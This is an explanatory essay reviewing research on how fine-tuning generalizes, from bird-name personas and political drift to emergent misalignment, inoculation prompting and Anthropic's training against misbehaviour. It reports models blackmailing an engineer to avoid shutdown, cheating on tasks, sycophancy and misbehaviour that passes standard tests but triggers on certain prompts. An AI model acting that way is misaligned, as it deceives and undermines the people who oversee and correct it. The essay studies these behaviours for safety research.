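Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a small set of new examples. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to use 19th-century bird names that have since died out. The model then answered questions about other subjects as if it were still the 19th century. It gave the number of US states as 38 and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

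The researchers who moved the coin in CoinRun knew which two rules they were comparing, but someone checking the bird model would have had to think of asking it about something unrelated to birds, such as the telegraph.

### Three descriptions of 208 answers

As Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues explain in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), each example asks for a bird species, and the answer is one of 208 disused American names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838), such as "Swallow-tailed Hawk". At least three descriptions fit all the answers:

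| Description of the speaker | Name a bird | Name a fish | How many US states are there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses old names for birds | old name | modern name | 50 |
| Uses old names | old name | old name | 50 |
| Speaks from the 19th century | old name | old name | fewer than 50 |

They differ only about other subjects, and the answer of 38 states fits the third description.

The figure of 38 states does not fit the date of the book, 1838, when the USA had 26 states. The country did not have 38 until 1876. Betley and colleagues use "19th-century persona" to mean a set of characters and behaviours that may share only the assumption that it is the 19th century. They do not claim that the model took on one consistent character.

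### Why the broad description won

Their explanation is based on probability. A modern assistant would hardly ever answer with only disused names, whereas a 19th-century speaker might. Suppose the modern assistant gives such a name in one answer out of a hundred, and the 19th-century speaker in one out of two. Each example then multiplies the odds in favour of the 19th-century speaker by 50, so five examples multiply them by more than 300 million.

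But a speaker who belongs to the 19th century only when naming birds, and is otherwise modern, would give the same answers with the same probability. If the odds between the broad and narrow versions were 1,000 to 1 before training, they are still 1,000 to 1 after 208 examples. The choice between them therefore depends on the starting odds, as it does with "green" and "grue".

Betley and colleagues suggest that those odds came from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. The collection probably included many 19th-century speakers, real and fictional, but none who spoke like a Victorian only when discussing birds. This resembles Goodman's entrenchment, since the network had made many predictions about 19th-century speakers and none about the mixed kind. Unlike Goodman's measure, pretraining also corrects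 the network when its predictions are wrong.

The researchers call this an explanation after the fact and offer no general way to predict what a dataset will do. The explanation must also account for other writers found in ordinary text. A modern birdwatcher writing about Audubon, for example, might list his disused names and still know that there are 50 states. Such writers may be too rare to matter, or may usually add that the names are out of date, but nobody could have been sure of that before the experiment.

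### The smallest change that fits

Another explanation is that learning to be harmful in general changes a network less than learning to be harmful on one topic. Betley and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Edward Turner and others fine-tuned models on harmful medical advice. The models could learn to give harmful advice only about medicine or to be harmful in general. For the same fit to the training examples, the narrow solution had a larger parameter norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the network's parameters).

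For example, suppose changing one number in a model by 3 makes all its answers harmful enough to fit the examples. The norm of that change is 3. To make only its medical answers harmful, the model might also need a second number to change by 4, cancelling the effect of the first change on every other subject. The norm of the two changes together is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If training favours small changes, it will favour the broad solution.

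Which solution is smaller depends on what the network can already represent. A network with a single number for "harmful about medicine only" could learn the narrow habit with one change. Like the length of a description, the norm measures simplicity relative to a starting point, which here came from pretraining.

Clarke and colleagues found that contrasting examples can change which solution is smallest. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b-it. Betley and colleagues had found a much weaker effect in open models than in GPT-4.1. In the training examples, every request answered with an old name began with "Michael:". Other requests began with "Alice:" or "James:" and were answered with names from Audubon's book that are still in use. The researchers then asked each model ten general questions and had another language model judge whether the answers sounded 19th-century.

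| Training examples | 19th-century answers to Michael |
|---|---|
| 600 with old names | at most 10% |
| The same 600, plus 20,000 with current names | 71.9% (Qwen), 77.3% (Gemma) |

Answers to other users stayed mostly modern. In a separate test with 5,000 examples, both models gave 19th-century answers at most 4.9% of the time, whether the names were all old or all current. The judge was lenient, so the true rates may be lower.

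It seems odd that thousands of modern names made the model sound more old-fashioned. Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model, illustrated here with small numbers. Suppose the strength of the 19th-century style for a bird request from Michael is 3*u* + *v*, where *u* is the weight on the request being about birds and *v* is the weight on it coming from Michael. The 3 reflects the assumption that the kind of request is more prominent than the name.

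The old-name examples require 3*u* + *v* = 1. The smallest weights that satisfy this are *u* = 0.3 and *v* = 0.1, so a general question from Michael, which is not a bird request, gets a strength of only 0.1. The current-name examples also require 3*u* = 0, so *v* must be 1, and a general question from Michael then gets a strength of 1.

The contrasting examples ruled out "old names for everyone", but they left "old names for Michael" and "the 19th century for Michael" equally possible. The models mostly followed the second, broader rule. Like "grue", this new rule has two parts, with one style for Michael and another for everyone else.

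### What determines how far a habit spreads

The size of the change is probably not the whole explanation. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice on one subject, then tested them on others. For each pair of subjects, the rates of unsafe advice rose together along roughly the same line for all five models, when plotted on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Changing weight decay, which penalizes large weights in the network, moved models along the line but hardly changed its slope. If small changes always favoured broad habits, a heavier penalty might have made the line steeper. But training also favours small changes in other ways, so this is only weak evidence against the explanation.

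Changing which layers of the network they trained made more difference. When they trained on medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 if they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 if they trained only the last three. Training later layers therefore let a model learn to give unsafe advice with less spread to other subjects. Sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, spread just as far in either case.

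How a model generalises also depends on what it already represents as similar. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close 822 test prompts were to the training prompts in the network's internal representations. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts tended to get more malicious answers. The average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

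This is close to Quine's view that a learner generalizes using a sense of similarity it has before the lesson starts. Li and colleagues use the result to argue against the idea that the model adopts an evil persona. When they made models act evil through instructions instead of training, distance had no such effect. Rewriting the same training content in another format, such as turning medical advice into computer code, also cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage (2026)* found a similar sensitivity to form. A few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length.

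Other results fit the persona account better. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues took a model that had only been pretrained and fine-tuned it on insecure code. The probability of a misaligned answer was about 58% when the training format labelled the code's author "assistant", and about 6% when the label was "User_2". The label evidently affected which speaker the network associated with the insecure code.

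*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether earlier training causes a later habit to spread. The researchers trained models under a fixed instruction, such as one to be playful, and measured how much more common a habit was under that instruction than under others. A habit of confirming users' wrong answers was 26.0 percentage points more common. In another run, they first used ordinary web text to train the model to respond to the playful instruction as it normally responded without one. When they then taught it the same habit, the gap was only 5.6 points. The first stage had made the two situations more alike for the model without teaching it the habit.

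The two accounts disagree about whether the network treats prompts or speakers as alike. In both accounts, what the network treats as alike depends on its training before the new examples.

### Economics lessons and the right-hand side

Few companies would use a dataset as odd as the bird names. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used more ordinary data. They wrote 200 questions about economics and answered each one from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced position. The answers were dry and factually defensible, and did not mention parties or politicians. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers.

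Another model scored the political lean of answers on other subjects from 0 to 1. Training on right-leaning economics answers moved the average score 0.186 to the right, and training on left-leaning ones moved it 0.168 to the left. Answers shifted on criminal justice, the environment, and even food and holidays, but hardly changed on questions such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing. Training on the balanced answers also moved GPT-4.1 somewhat to the right of where it had started.

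The researchers also asked the models to choose physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork in the road.

| Choice | Original model | After right-leaning economics | After left-leaning economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right rather than left | 45% | 49% | 36% |
| Starboard rather than port | 47% | 58% | 46% |
| East rather than west | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Economists would not include steering a boat in a description of free-market views. The word "right", which people use for both, probably links them, and the unchanged result for east and west supports this explanation.

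The effect was weaker in Gemma-3, an open model, where the shifts were 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of general training data, the left-leaning version kept about half its shift and still differed significantly from the original in all ten political and cultural categories, while the right-leaning version differed significantly in only two.

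Graham and colleagues also put five of the economics examples in the original model's prompt instead of training on them. This produced most of the same shift on economics questions. On other subjects, the shift was usually in the same direction but smaller, and the right-leaning examples often had very little effect. A developer could use such a prompt to preview the effects of training with little compute, but a reassuring result would not prove that training was safe. Graham and colleagues chose their test categories by hand and acknowledge that they could catch only the shifts they had thought to look for.

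Reading the data is also an unreliable way to draw up the list. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested machine learning researchers on 64 datasets with known side effects. The researchers predicted the effect correctly in 63% of trials, when guessing would have given 50%. A leading language model was correct in 86% on the same datasets, perhaps because it had learned similar associations from similar text. Many of the datasets came from a search for surprising effects, so people may do better with ordinary ones. But thinking of a side effect without options to choose from is presumably harder.

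### An instruction that accounts for the examples

Developers can influence which description a model learns if they know what they want to avoid. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model used both Spanish and capitals on other subjects too. They then added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example without changing the answers. When tested without that instruction, the resulting model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the added instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with ordinary capitalization.

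The odds for the bird names show why this might work. Suppose every training example had begun with an instruction to speak as if it were the 19th century. A modern assistant following that instruction would also give old names, perhaps half the time. Each example would then be equally probable for both speakers, so it would not change the odds. Tan and colleagues give a similar explanation, that if the instruction already produces the behaviour, training puts less pressure on the network to change how it behaves without the instruction.

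They also tested the method on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, one of which contained only harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced later misalignment for all three. For insecure code, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors also worked, but a similarly worded one that left out the errors did not, so the instruction had to describe the behaviour.

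What an instruction describes can depend on earlier training. The researchers taught another model that Alice writes in capitals and Bob writes in Spanish, then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. Adding "You are Bob" to these examples limited the model's later use of Spanish about as well as naming the language did. "You are Alice" was less effective at limiting capitals, and the researchers could not explain why.

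Inoculation can also leave the habit in place for some prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the training instruction, even if the prompt meant the opposite. Inoculation may attach the unwanted description to a kind of prompt that the tests do not include, rather than remove it.

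Betley and colleagues expect inoculation to help with cases like the bird names, but point out that someone first has to know which generalization to prevent. A developer who saw only a list of birds would have little reason to write an instruction about the 19th century. Zhao and colleagues tried a method that does not require naming the habit. While training a model by reinforcement learning, they penalized changes to a reference persona, which someone still has to choose. This cut the rate at which the model cheated on its tasks from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and kept the gains in accuracy.

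### Training on reasons instead of test cases

Anthropic faced the problem of choosing a description when it tried to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant did not misbehave. Misbehaviour on three such tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

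The researchers then generated new answers under instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant still refused the bait in these answers, but it also tended to discuss its values. Misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

These examples fit both "behave ethically" and "behave ethically when a scenario looks like this one". Training on them did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits of a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such scenarios, almost never used blackmail in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios.

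Kutasov and colleagues had more success with examples that looked less like the test. In these examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. About 3 million tokens (pieces of words) of these conversations did as well on the original tests as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the resulting model also did better on the separate audit. Training on advice about ethical dilemmas was not enough by itself. The rate of misbehaviour was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave.

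Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its safety training had partly taught it how Claude behaves rather than how any AI should behave. The researchers thought that in other cases it relied on expectations from pretraining, including those from science fiction about dangerous machines. In a separate experiment, they tried to change such expectations by training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs before the usual conversations. This cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

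These results are good evidence that developers can steer a model towards a broader description by giving reasons and by changing what it learned earlier. The results come from one company's models. The audits cover a limited set of situations, and Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they did not test.
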